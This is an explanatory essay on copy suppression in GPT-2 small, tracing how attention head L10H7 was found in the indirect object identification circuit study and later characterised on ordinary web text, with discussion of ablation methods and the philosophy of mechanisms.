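# Copy suppression: a language-model behaviour discovered through its mechanism

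## Attention heads, predictions and what counts as a phenomenon

Copy suppression is a behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When the early part of the model predicts a word that already appears in the input, a later part attends back to that word and lowers its probability. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues named and described the behaviour in *Copy Suppression* (2023), which introduces it with the proverb "All's fair in love and war". Given the proverb up to "and", the intact model does not repeat "love", but it does when one small component is removed, producing "All's fair in love and love".

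The component is an attention head, one of 144 in the model, labelled L10H7 because it is head 7 in layer 10. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Researchers in this field usually pick something a model does and then look for the parts responsible. In this case they had identified the part before anyone had described what it does across ordinary text, and philosophers of science have views on whether an inquiry can properly proceed in that order.

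### From text to a prediction

A language model like GPT-2 small takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of describing transformers that the later studies of GPT-2 small adopted. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and adds information about the token's position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of the twelve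 layers has twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs to the stream. Later components can't overwrite earlier output, so they can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, freeing space in the stream for other uses, though those heads attended mostly to the current token rather than earlier ones.

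After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into scores. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's score, and the score, or logit, is the dot product of this vector with the stream. A function called the softmax then turns logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, its probability is

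p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(k)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much of it came from a given head. A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the stream, so the contributions add up exactly only if that scale is held fixed.

To see what a negative contribution does, suppose only three tokens can follow "All's fair in love and", and one head adds −2 to the logit of "love" and nothing to the other two.

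| Candidate | Logit without the head | Probability | Logit with the head | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | 70.5% | 2 | 24.5% |
| war | 3 | 25.9% | 3 | 66.5% |
| peace | 1 | 3.5% | 1 | 9.0% |

The head did not change the logit of "war", but "war" is now the most likely token because probabilities have to sum to one. Adding −2 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by exp(−2), about 0.135, so the odds on "love" drop from 2.39 to 0.32. The same −2 applied to a token that starts at 1% lowers it to about 0.14% and barely changes the other probabilities. A head that lowers a token's logit has a large effect on the prediction only where the rest of the model gives that token a high probability.

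Whether the effect helps depends on the text. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the head cuts the loss from 1.35 to 0.41 if that token is "war", but raises it from 0.35 to 1.41 if it is "love". The head therefore lowers the average loss only if the next word is not "love" more than 53% of the time, which would mean that the original 70.5% probability for "love" was too high.

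### What fixes a head's behaviour

A head does two separable jobs, and each has its own weights. At every position (the destination) it distributes a fixed quantity of attention over that position and the ones before it (the sources). The weights that decide this distribution make up the QK circuit, after the "query" the head computes at the destination and the "key" it computes at each source. A query and a key that match well give a high score, and another softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") fixes what the head writes once it attends. In symbols, the head's output at destination d is

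h(d) = Σ A(d,s) · W_OV · x(s),

where the sum runs over sources s, x(s) is the residual stream at the source, A(d,s) is the attention weight that the QK circuit produces, and W_OV is the matrix of the OV circuit.

Elhage and colleagues defend the separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording where every head attends, and then running it again with those attention patterns frozen. In the attention-only models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and what a source token contributes through a head depends only on that token and the attention it receives.

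One can also read the OV circuit as a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, but the diagonal is informative because it shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. A head with a strongly positive diagonal copies the tokens it attends to. Copying seems to be very common. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, ten of the twelve heads counted as copying heads on their summary measure, which they regarded as strong evidence but not proof. A head with a strongly negative diagonal lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to.

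The QK circuit in a late layer can respond to more than the input tokens. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" contains the original token plus everything the ten earlier layers have added, which may include a partial prediction of the next word. The head builds its query from all of this, so it can attend to "love" because earlier layers are predicting "love". Copy suppression depends on this ability.

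### Looking inside and intervening

The logit lens is a way of reading a model's predictions before its final layer. A researcher applies the unembedding to an intermediate state of the residual stream, skipping the remaining layers, and sees which tokens score highest. Applied to the output of one head, the same operation shows which tokens the head promotes and which it demotes. The method assumes that middle layers represent tokens in much the same way as the final layer, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its output can be hard to interpret even where it appears to work, because the representation drifts from layer to layer. McDougall and colleagues use the lens on GPT-2 small both to find examples of copy suppression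 and to measure it, so some of this concern applies to their results.

A reading of this kind is only an observation. To learn whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. The crudest way is ablation, which means disabling the component, for example by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried zero ablation on GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of texts. In the invented example, suppose the head adds −0.3 to the logit of "love" on average. Mean ablation then replaces the −2 with −0.3, and the probability of "love" rises to 64%, slightly below the 70.5% that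 zero ablation would give.

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the texts used to compute the average and keeps whatever is constant. If every text has a name at a certain point, and only the name differs, the ablated head's output still indicates that a name occurred there, but not which one. The result therefore depends on the texts chosen, and two researchers who choose different texts may reach different conclusions about the same head.

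Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that the damage from an ablation may reflect a disturbance of the whole network rather than the loss of one function, because networks tend to spread a piece of information over many units and use each unit for several purposes. They prefer interventions that replace an activation (any intermediate value the network computes) with another meaningful one, such as activation patching. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" while replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses in answering.

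Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures a head's effect along particular routes. A head's output can affect the logits directly or by changing what a later head does, and ordinary patching combines these effects. In path patching, the researcher runs the model on one text and replaces the head's output with its value from a second text, but only along chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, Wang and colleagues let the replacement pass through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through any other attention head. This distinguishes a head that lowers a word's logit itself from one that only causes another head to lower it.

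### Circuits, mechanisms and phenomena

Interpretability researchers usually state their results in terms of circuits. A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. (The older terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are narrower and refer to the weights inside a single head.) Researchers test a proposed circuit by knocking out everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

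The nearest philosophical term for this is "mechanism". On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised in a way that makes them responsible for it. Older definitions also required, for instance, that the mechanism perform a function. The minimal definition doesn't, which suits this case because McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why language models form components that suppress copying.

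The definition ties every mechanism to a phenomenon. GPT-2 small has no single mechanism, only mechanisms for particular things it does, and the phenomenon determines which parts of the model belong to each one. Language models show why such a criterion is needed. The weights of GPT-2 small are public, so anyone can write out the complete calculation that leads from a text to a prediction. Millière and Buckner argue that this description would explain nothing about the model's behaviour in a given context, because it only redescribes what the network does without picking out the causes that matter.

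Discussions of what counts as a phenomenon usually start from the distinction between data and phenomena that the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward drew in "Saving the Phenomena" (1988). Data are the records that a particular investigation produces, and they are affected by its instruments, samples and accidents. A phenomenon is a stable, repeatable pattern for which the data are evidence, and which other procedures could also detect. Their best-known example is the melting point of lead. A chemist who melts several samples gets slightly different thermometer readings, which are data. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 °C. A theory of metals has to explain the melting point, but it isn't expected to explain why one reading was a fraction of a degree high.

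For a language model, the data include the logits on one prompt or the change in loss after one ablation. These data vary for different reasons than a chemist's measurements do. GPT-2 small gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same text, so rerunning a prompt adds no evidence. The variation comes from the researcher's choices of which prompts to try, which texts to average over in a mean ablation, and which quantity to report. The result for "All's fair in love and" is therefore a single datum. It becomes evidence of a phenomenon if the pattern holds on texts that nobody picked for the purpose, and if methods with different weaknesses agree on it.

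### The usual order of work

Philosophers who write about mechanisms mostly describe inquiry as starting from the phenomenon. In *Explanation*, the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen write that in biology, identifying phenomena "precedes and invites explaining them". The next step is decomposition, in which the investigator works out what simpler operations could add up to the behaviour, or what working parts the system contains. Eventually the investigator tries to assign operations to parts, which they call localisation. Their main example is cellular respiration, by which cells harvest energy from food. Biologists already knew in the 19th century that cells do this. In the mid-20th century, cell biologists divided the process into three major operations and located each in its own region of the cell. The explanation is complete when it shows how the parts work together to produce the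 behaviour that prompted the search.

Biologists do sometimes find a part before they know what it does. George Palade found the inner membrane of the mitochondrion with an electron microscope in 1952, several years before anyone knew its function. Microscopists had been seeing the Golgi apparatus in cells since the 19th century, but many biologists suspected that their own staining methods had created it. Those doubts faded only when Palade showed that newly made proteins travel there. But when Palade found the inner membrane, biologists had already known about respiration for decades, and they had yet to learn how the membrane contributed to it.

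With copy suppression, researchers did not start from an observation that the model holds back from repeating words. In 2022 Wang and colleagues were explaining how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence when they found two heads that worked against the right answer. A year later McDougall and colleagues asked what those heads do on text in general. The behaviour would have been hard to notice from outside, because when the head works well, its visible effect is that a mistake does not happen. The intact model continues the proverb correctly, as one would expect of any competent model, and nothing in that output suggests that part of the network was about to write "love" again or that another part prevented it. The pattern appears only when someone looks inside the model or removes the head, so the tools that researchers normally use to explain a phenomenon were also the only means of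 discovering this one.

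## The task study that found two heads working against the right answer

In 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain how GPT-2 small performs a single task, from input tokens to prediction. They chose indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the correct name, here "Mary". The sentence names two people and then repeats one as the giver, so the other must be the receiver.

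A companion post by the team, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, describes this kind of work as "streetlight interpretability", because researchers study behaviours they already know about and expect to explain. IOI suited the team because a simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The team concedes that such a task is probably easier to interpret than most of what a language model does.

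### Fifteen templates and one score

The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 English first names and with common words for places and objects. Each of these words was a single token, so the words lined up across sentences. Each template had two versions that differed in which name came first.

They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the subject ("John") from the logit of the indirect object ("Mary"). This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, which had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. But the right name's probability averaged only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than these two names. The logit difference leaves out those words, and it also stays the same if a head lowers both names' logits by the same amount.

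### Working back from the logits

The team started at the end of the calculation and used path patching to find which heads affect the logits directly. They paired each IOI sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no single right answer. For each head in turn, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the one it made on the paired sentence. If the average logit difference fell, the head had been helping the right name, because the replacement removes its information about who is who.

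Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large fall in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to the indirect object, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and raise its logit, so the team called them name mover heads. The team then looked for the heads that influence the name movers' queries, and worked back to the first layers in the same way. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

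| Class | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
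| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" more strongly if the name movers stop working |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

Deciding which heads belong to the circuit is partly a matter of judgement. The team admits that it chose the eight backup heads by an arbitrary cut-off, and Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads in an earlier workshop abstract. The 26 heads also do not do the task alone. The circuit contains no MLPs, but the team left them running in all its experiments, and knocking out every MLP after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

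### Two heads with the opposite sign

The search that found the name movers also found heads 10.7 (L10H7 in the later work) and 11.10. Patching either one greatly increased the logit difference, so in the intact model both heads were narrowing the gap between "Mary" and "John".

A head can narrow that gap by lowering the logit for "Mary" or by raising the one for "John", and the logit difference alone doesn't show which. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues had plotted a head's attention to a name against how far its output points along that name's unembedding vector. More attention went with a higher score for the name, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They report that heads 10.7 and 11.10 share all the properties of name movers except that they write in the opposite direction, so they attend to the right name and lower its logit.

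The second test examined the heads' OV circuits. The team took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that token, and applied the unembedding. The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was then among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two opposing heads, the team first reversed the sign of the OV matrix and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Without the reversal, the attended name is therefore almost always among the five tokens in the whole vocabulary whose logits the head lowers most.

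The team called the two heads negative name mover heads, but the copy score doesn't depend on which name is the right answer. A head with these weights lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to, so it would improve the logit difference if it attended to "John". It works against the right answer on this task because of where it attends, which the copy score doesn't measure.

The team did not determine why the two heads attend to "Mary", because it looked only for the heads that steer the name movers' attention. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which breaks weight matrices down into simpler components, has since partly explained this for head 11.10. The S-inhibition signal from head 8.6 feeds into 11.10's query, much as it does for the name movers. The paper still uses the 2022 label for the head.

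### The hedging conjecture

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge", so that it avoids a high loss when it makes a mistake. They did not develop the idea further, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 95% in situations where that name is right only 80% of the time. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the average loss is 0.64. A head that subtracts 1.56 from the name's logit lowers its probability to 80% and the average loss to 0.50, the lowest possible in those situations. Training could therefore favour a head that opposes predictions that are usually correct.

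The IOI sentences can't show whether this happens, because they are built so that the indirect object is always the right answer, and lowering its probability always increases the loss. A benefit could appear only on text where the model favours an earlier name but the next word is something else, and the paper reports no measurement of the loss on such text. The conjecture was a reasonable guess about why the heads exist, but the study's only evidence for it was that they lower the model's confidence.

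### Testing the circuit

The team set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. One of them, faithfulness, is the distance |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the average after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit C. A lower score is better. The circuit scored 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

*Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* describes how the team took two attempts to choose the texts for the mean ablation. They first averaged over IOI sentences, and ablating the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to do almost nothing, because the averaged output still indicated that a name was repeated, though not which one. They then switched to the sentences with three unrelated names, which contain no repetition.

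Completeness requires that the circuit and the model respond alike when researchers remove the same heads from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. Even a perfectly faithful circuit can fail this test if the model contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, because removing that copy would ruin the circuit but leave the model working. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. When they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Three of the four sets they list include head 10.7, but each set mixes several classes, so it's hard to say which part of the account fails.

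Minimality requires that, for every head v in the circuit C, there is some set K of heads such that removing v after K noticeably changes the logit difference, as measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. The negative heads passed easily. With 11.10 already removed, removing 10.7 raised the circuit's logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. With 10.7 already removed, removing 11.10 raised it from 3.27 to 4.07. The criterion uses the absolute value of the change, so a head can pass by hindering the task as well as by helping.

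Without its negative heads, the circuit reaches a final value of 4.07, which is 0.51 above the full model's 3.56. The complete circuit falls short of the model by about the same amount, so faithfulness alone gives little reason to include the negative heads. These figures are approximate, since the same appendix lists 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the faithfulness result implies about 3.10.

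The team also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads from the name movers, the S-inhibition and previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It scored 0.1 on faithfulness, closer to the model than the full circuit's 0.46, although the paper calls the two scores comparable. The simpler circuit leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and three heads from other classes. Most of the backup heads push the logit difference up and the negative heads push it down, so errors from omitting both can cancel. The closer score therefore doesn't show that the negative heads make the circuit worse. The simpler circuit also did visibly worse on completeness when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

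Other checks gave the circuit weaker support. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues specified connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads, and that faithfulness scores depend heavily on such choices. One of the original team later applied causal scrubbing, a stricter test that also replaces activations inside the circuit wherever the change should not matter if the hypothesis is correct. In results posted under *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference in a lenient version of the test and 22% in a stricter one, with very large variation between sentences. Path patching measured the effect of the two negative heads directly in the full model, so that result holds even if the rest of the circuit is incomplete.

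### Negative by which measure

Wang and colleagues chose what to explain before they looked inside the model, and then described every head by its effect on one number, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Whether a head that lowers this number belongs to the mechanism depends on how we state the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is that GPT-2 small completes the sentence with "Mary", the negative heads are an obstacle that the mechanism overcomes. If it is that the model puts "Mary" ahead of "John" by 3.56 logits on average, the negative heads are part of the mechanism, because the average would be higher without them.

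Benchmark designers have run into the same ambiguity. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, found that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help with a task and finding all the components that affect it. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. One of their two scores rewards high values of f. The other rewards values close to 1 and is supposed to give credit for finding negative components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the second score can do the reverse. A method that ranks components by the size of their effect puts the negative ones into its circuits, which pulls f down and away from 1, so the method loses points for having found them.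 The objection seems right for small circuits that do not yet contain enough of the helpful heads to balance the negative ones.

Whether researchers notice the heads can also depend on the measure they use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on sentences with three unrelated names and restored one head's output at a time from the original IOI sentence. Restoring a negative head should make the original answer less likely. But that answer's probability was already about 0.0005, which left it almost no room to fall, so neither negative head stood out. The effect was visible when they measured the logit difference instead. If the 2022 team had scored heads by probability in this way, it could easily have missed both.

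Optimizing for the logit difference can also hide the heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an algorithm that prunes connections from a model until only a circuit remains. When the objective was to keep the logit difference high, the algorithm did not recover the negative heads at any setting, which makes sense because removing them increases the logit difference. When the objective was to match the model's whole output distribution, the algorithm found them at a permissive setting, along with many heads that are not in the 2022 circuit. The 2022 team found the negative heads because it measured both the size and the sign of each head's effect and investigated large effects in either direction.

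The amount by which the two heads lower the logit difference varies, even on IOI sentences. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, one negative head lowered it less and the other, 10.7, slightly raised it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured how much the heads' effect depends on the name movers, using 128 pairs of names in eight sentence forms. Removing both negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 in the intact model, but by only 0.44 when the name movers had already been removed. The negative heads' effect therefore depends heavily on other heads having first promoted the name, and a label based on their average effect in the intact model leaves this out.

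An experiment in an appendix to the 2022 paper suggests that the heads are not specific to names. The team ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the second half, the right continuation is always the token that came next the first time. Most of the name movers and backup heads contributed positively to that token, and the negative heads contributed negatively. Wang and colleagues took this to suggest that these heads are involved in predictions beyond IOI. Since random tokens are rarely names, the term "negative name mover" may be too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later discussed negative mover heads in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

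In both the random sequences and the IOI sentences, the right answer is a token that already appears in the text, so a head that pushes against repeating earlier tokens will look harmful every time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) criticizes the IOI work more broadly, arguing that explaining a narrow set of prompt formats limits what one learns about the full model. Finding out whether the negative heads ever help required looking at text where repeating an earlier word would be a mistake. In a list of open problems that accompanies Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Alexandre Variengien, one of the 2022 team, asked what the heads do outside IOI and whether anyone could find examples where they help predict the next token.

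## What the head does on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues set aside the IOI task and studied L10H7 on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web pages OpenAI trained GPT-2 on. There they found many of the examples Variengien had asked for. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy identified the pattern they call copy suppression, and their co-author Cody Rushing found it independently while studying how some heads compensate when researchers ablate others.

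The team released the study as a preprint in October 2023 and published it in November 2024. The observations stayed the same, but the subject named in the subtitle widened from "an attention head" to "a motif in language model attention heads", meaning a pattern that several components share.

The authors also replaced the 2022 label with a broader one. They use "negative head" for any head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens. The new label is not limited to names or to a task with a right answer, but it does not specify which tokens a head suppresses or when.

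### The three steps

The paper describes what the head does on ordinary text as copy suppression, which it defines in three steps. One of its examples begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the next word on the web page is "passwords".

In the first step, prior copying, the layers before layer 10 predict a token that is already in the context, in this case "Adobe". In the second step, attention, L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "Adobe". In the third step, suppression, the head writes a vector pointing away from the unembedding vector of "Adobe", which lowers that token's logit and so makes "passwords" more likely.

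Another example mentions a tourist area in Beijing and goes on "A university in". The earlier layers predict "Beijing" again, the head attends to the first "Beijing" and lowers its logit, and the text continues with "Northeastern". The model makes a different kind of mistake in a third example, where it is about to follow "cocaine and" with a second "cocaine", which hardly any writer would do. A passage about Beijing could easily mention a university in Beijing, so the early prediction there was a sensible guess that happened to be wrong.

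The three steps can occur whether or not the copied token is wrong. A head that lowers "Beijing" when "Beijing" is the correct next token is still suppressing a copy, but it makes the prediction worse. The definition also doesn't specify how strong the suppression is, and McDougall and colleagues say they do not explain precisely when the head suppresses a token or how much it does so in different contexts.

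### Counting cases in OpenWebText

To find out how often the pattern occurs, the authors mean-ablated L10H7 and looked for the completions (single next-token predictions) where this raised the loss. They sampled from the 5% where the head had the greatest effect. This 5% accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect across the dataset. They then turned each step into a condition a program can check.

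| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prior copying | The ten most likely next tokens at the head's input include one that is already in the context |
| Attention | That token is one of the two that the head attends to most |
| Suppression | That token is one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most |

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions.

The first condition applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before layer 10. Only two layers remain, so the mismatch between intermediate and final representations is probably smaller than it would be halfway through the model. A comma, "the" or a name that the text keeps using will often meet the condition, because it is both in the context and among the ten likeliest continuations out of 50,000 tokens. This happens more often as the context grows. A token can also meet the condition without the earlier layers having copied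 it. Those layers could favour "Beijing" after "A university in" partly because many universities are there.

The second condition links the head's attention to the predicted token, but it ranks tokens without setting a minimum attention weight. In the 5% of completions where the head was most useful, the two tokens it attended to most, excluding the start-of-text marker, had an average attention weight of 0.21. So a token can meet the condition with a modest share of the head's attention.

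The suppression condition is the hardest to meet by accident, since a random token would be among the ten most suppressed about 0.02% of the time. Most heads in the model would also fail it, because they raise the logits of the tokens they attend to. The result still depends on setting the cutoff at ten. In a separate count, the authors took pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 gave the source more than 10% of its attention. The source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of these pairs. They also report that it was in the top ten but not first in 42% of pairs. If both percentages refer to the same set of pairs, the source token was the most suppressed in only about 36%.

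The 80% figure also covers less than "80% of what the head does". The authors chose completions where removing the head did the most damage, so the sample contains no cases where the head made the prediction worse. This group accounts for half of the head's benefit, so the qualifying completions account for about 40% if they are typical of the group. For the rest of the text, the paper relies on an ablation that keeps only copy suppression and preserves 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

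### A small average effect

McDougall and colleagues measured L10H7's direct effect on the logits separately from its indirect effect through later components. Cutting the direct path raised the average loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102, from about 3.03, and cutting the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. A footnote in the paper gives the head's direct effect as above 0.05, which does not match the 0.0102 in the paper's figure.

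An increase of 0.0102 is about a third of one percent of the loss. Because the loss is a logarithm, this increase would multiply the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by exp(−0.0102), lowering it by about 1%, from 4.83% to 4.78%. But the effect is concentrated. If half of it falls on a twentieth of the completions, the head lowers the loss there by at least 0.1 on average, which makes the correct token about a tenth more likely.

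About half of the indirect effect passes through L11H10, the other negative head in the 2022 circuit, which also suppresses copies. When L10H7 has lowered the logit of "love", L11H10 has less of a prediction to respond to. If researchers block L10H7's output from reaching L11H10 but let it reach the logits, both heads push against "love" at full strength and lower its logit too far. Cutting all the indirect paths increased the loss by 0.0016, while cutting all except the one through L11H10 increased it by 0.0008.

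L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps, which surprised the researchers. Some harm is unavoidable, since text often does repeat itself. L10H7 isn't unusual in this, as most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, do harm on the majority of completions even though their average effect is beneficial. Training lowers the average loss, and a head can contribute to that through large gains on a minority of predictions.

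The OpenWebText sample was selected for cases where the head helps, so its bias is the opposite of that in the IOI sentences, which show only the head's harmful effects. The sample still shows that the head helps on some natural text and that most of these cases fit one description.

### Words that escape, and words that go down together

L10H7 suppresses some kinds of words more than others. The authors calculated from the weights what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. Many of the least suppressed tokens are function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to", which do grammatical work and carry little meaning of their own. The authors counted 3,724 tokens, about 7% of the vocabulary, as escaping suppression, but they do not give the cut-off they used. A random sample of these tokens also contained many connectives and few nouns.

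The exception for words like "of" makes sense for a head that is useful because it suppresses bad repetitions. A text that has used "Adobe" once is much more likely than a random web page to use it again, so a model has reason to copy the word and can overdo it. An earlier "of" hardly changes the chance of another, because nearly every text contains many of them.

The head also often suppresses other forms of the word it attends to. In 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first. The authors inspected these pairs and wrote rules for when two tokens are related, covering capital letters, a leading space, singular and plural, words built on the same root, and the different ways GPT-2 splits a word into tokens. In 90% of these pairs, the most suppressed token was related to the attended one under the rules.

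| Token in the context | Token the model was about to predict | Actual next token | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prisons" | "prison" | a dash | Singular and plural |
| "VR", from "SteamVR" | "VR" with a space before it | "reality" | Leading space |
| "keley", from "Berkeley" | "Berkeley" | "California" | Tokenization |
| "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" | Verb form and capital letter |

The third row looks odd because of how GPT-2's tokenizer splits text. "Berkeley" with a space before it is one token, but without the space, as at the start of a line, it is split into "Ber" and "keley". A program that compares tokens therefore treats "keley" and "Berkeley" as different.

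One might suspect that this is a side effect of geometry. Related tokens have similar vectors, so a head that pushes against one will also push against the other. The authors checked the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between the attended token and the related token that the head suppressed most, it averaged 0.520. Suppose the head wrote exactly against the attended token's unembedding vector u(s). The change in the logit of a related token r would then be proportional to

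−u(r) · u(s) = −|u(r)| |u(s)| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors, while the attended token's own logit would change in proportion to −|u(s)|². For the related token to fall further, |u(r)| cos θ would have to exceed |u(s)|. With a cosine of 0.52, its vector would need to be about 1.9 times as long. That could happen for some pairs, but it is an unlikely explanation for 90% of these cases, and the authors also conclude that similarity is only part of the story.

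They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description, meaning that the head suppresses all tokens related to the one it attends to. "Semantic" is too broad a term for their rules, which count "prison" and "prisons" as related but not "prison" and "jail". They therefore mostly measured suppression across forms of the same word.

The finding also shows that the three-step definition is a little too narrow. In the prison example, the context contains only the plural of the token that the early layers predict. Such a case meets the first condition only if "prisons" was also among the ten most likely tokens. Some of the 20% of completions that failed the conditions may therefore be copy suppression of a word with a different ending. We can't tell how many, but they would make the 80% figure too low.

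### Confidence and calibration

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues tested a similar idea by measuring how each head affects the model's confidence.

Their first measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates probability on a few. It is defined as

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t),

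where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The authors computed the entropy of the final prediction with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower it, as one would expect if the layers gradually settle on an answer. L10H7 raises it more than any other head, and 11.10 and 8.10 also stand out.

In the invented example with "love", "war" and "peace", the head's −2 raises the entropy from 0.71 to 0.83. Lowering the leading candidate usually raises entropy, so the entropy result nearly follows from copy suppression and adds little independent support for it.

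Calibration is more informative because it compares confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Let c(p) be the share of predictions made with probability p that turn out to be right. The gap d(p) = c(p) − p is then zero everywhere for a perfectly calibrated model. The authors compared this gap with d*(p), the gap for an imaginary model that is always completely certain, and scaled the result so that the imaginary model scores 1 and a perfectly calibrated one scores 0. A formula with these properties is

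overconfidence = ∫ d(p) d*(p) dp / ∫ d*(p)² dp.

A model that is too confident at some probabilities and too cautious at others could score near zero on this measure, because the errors can cancel.

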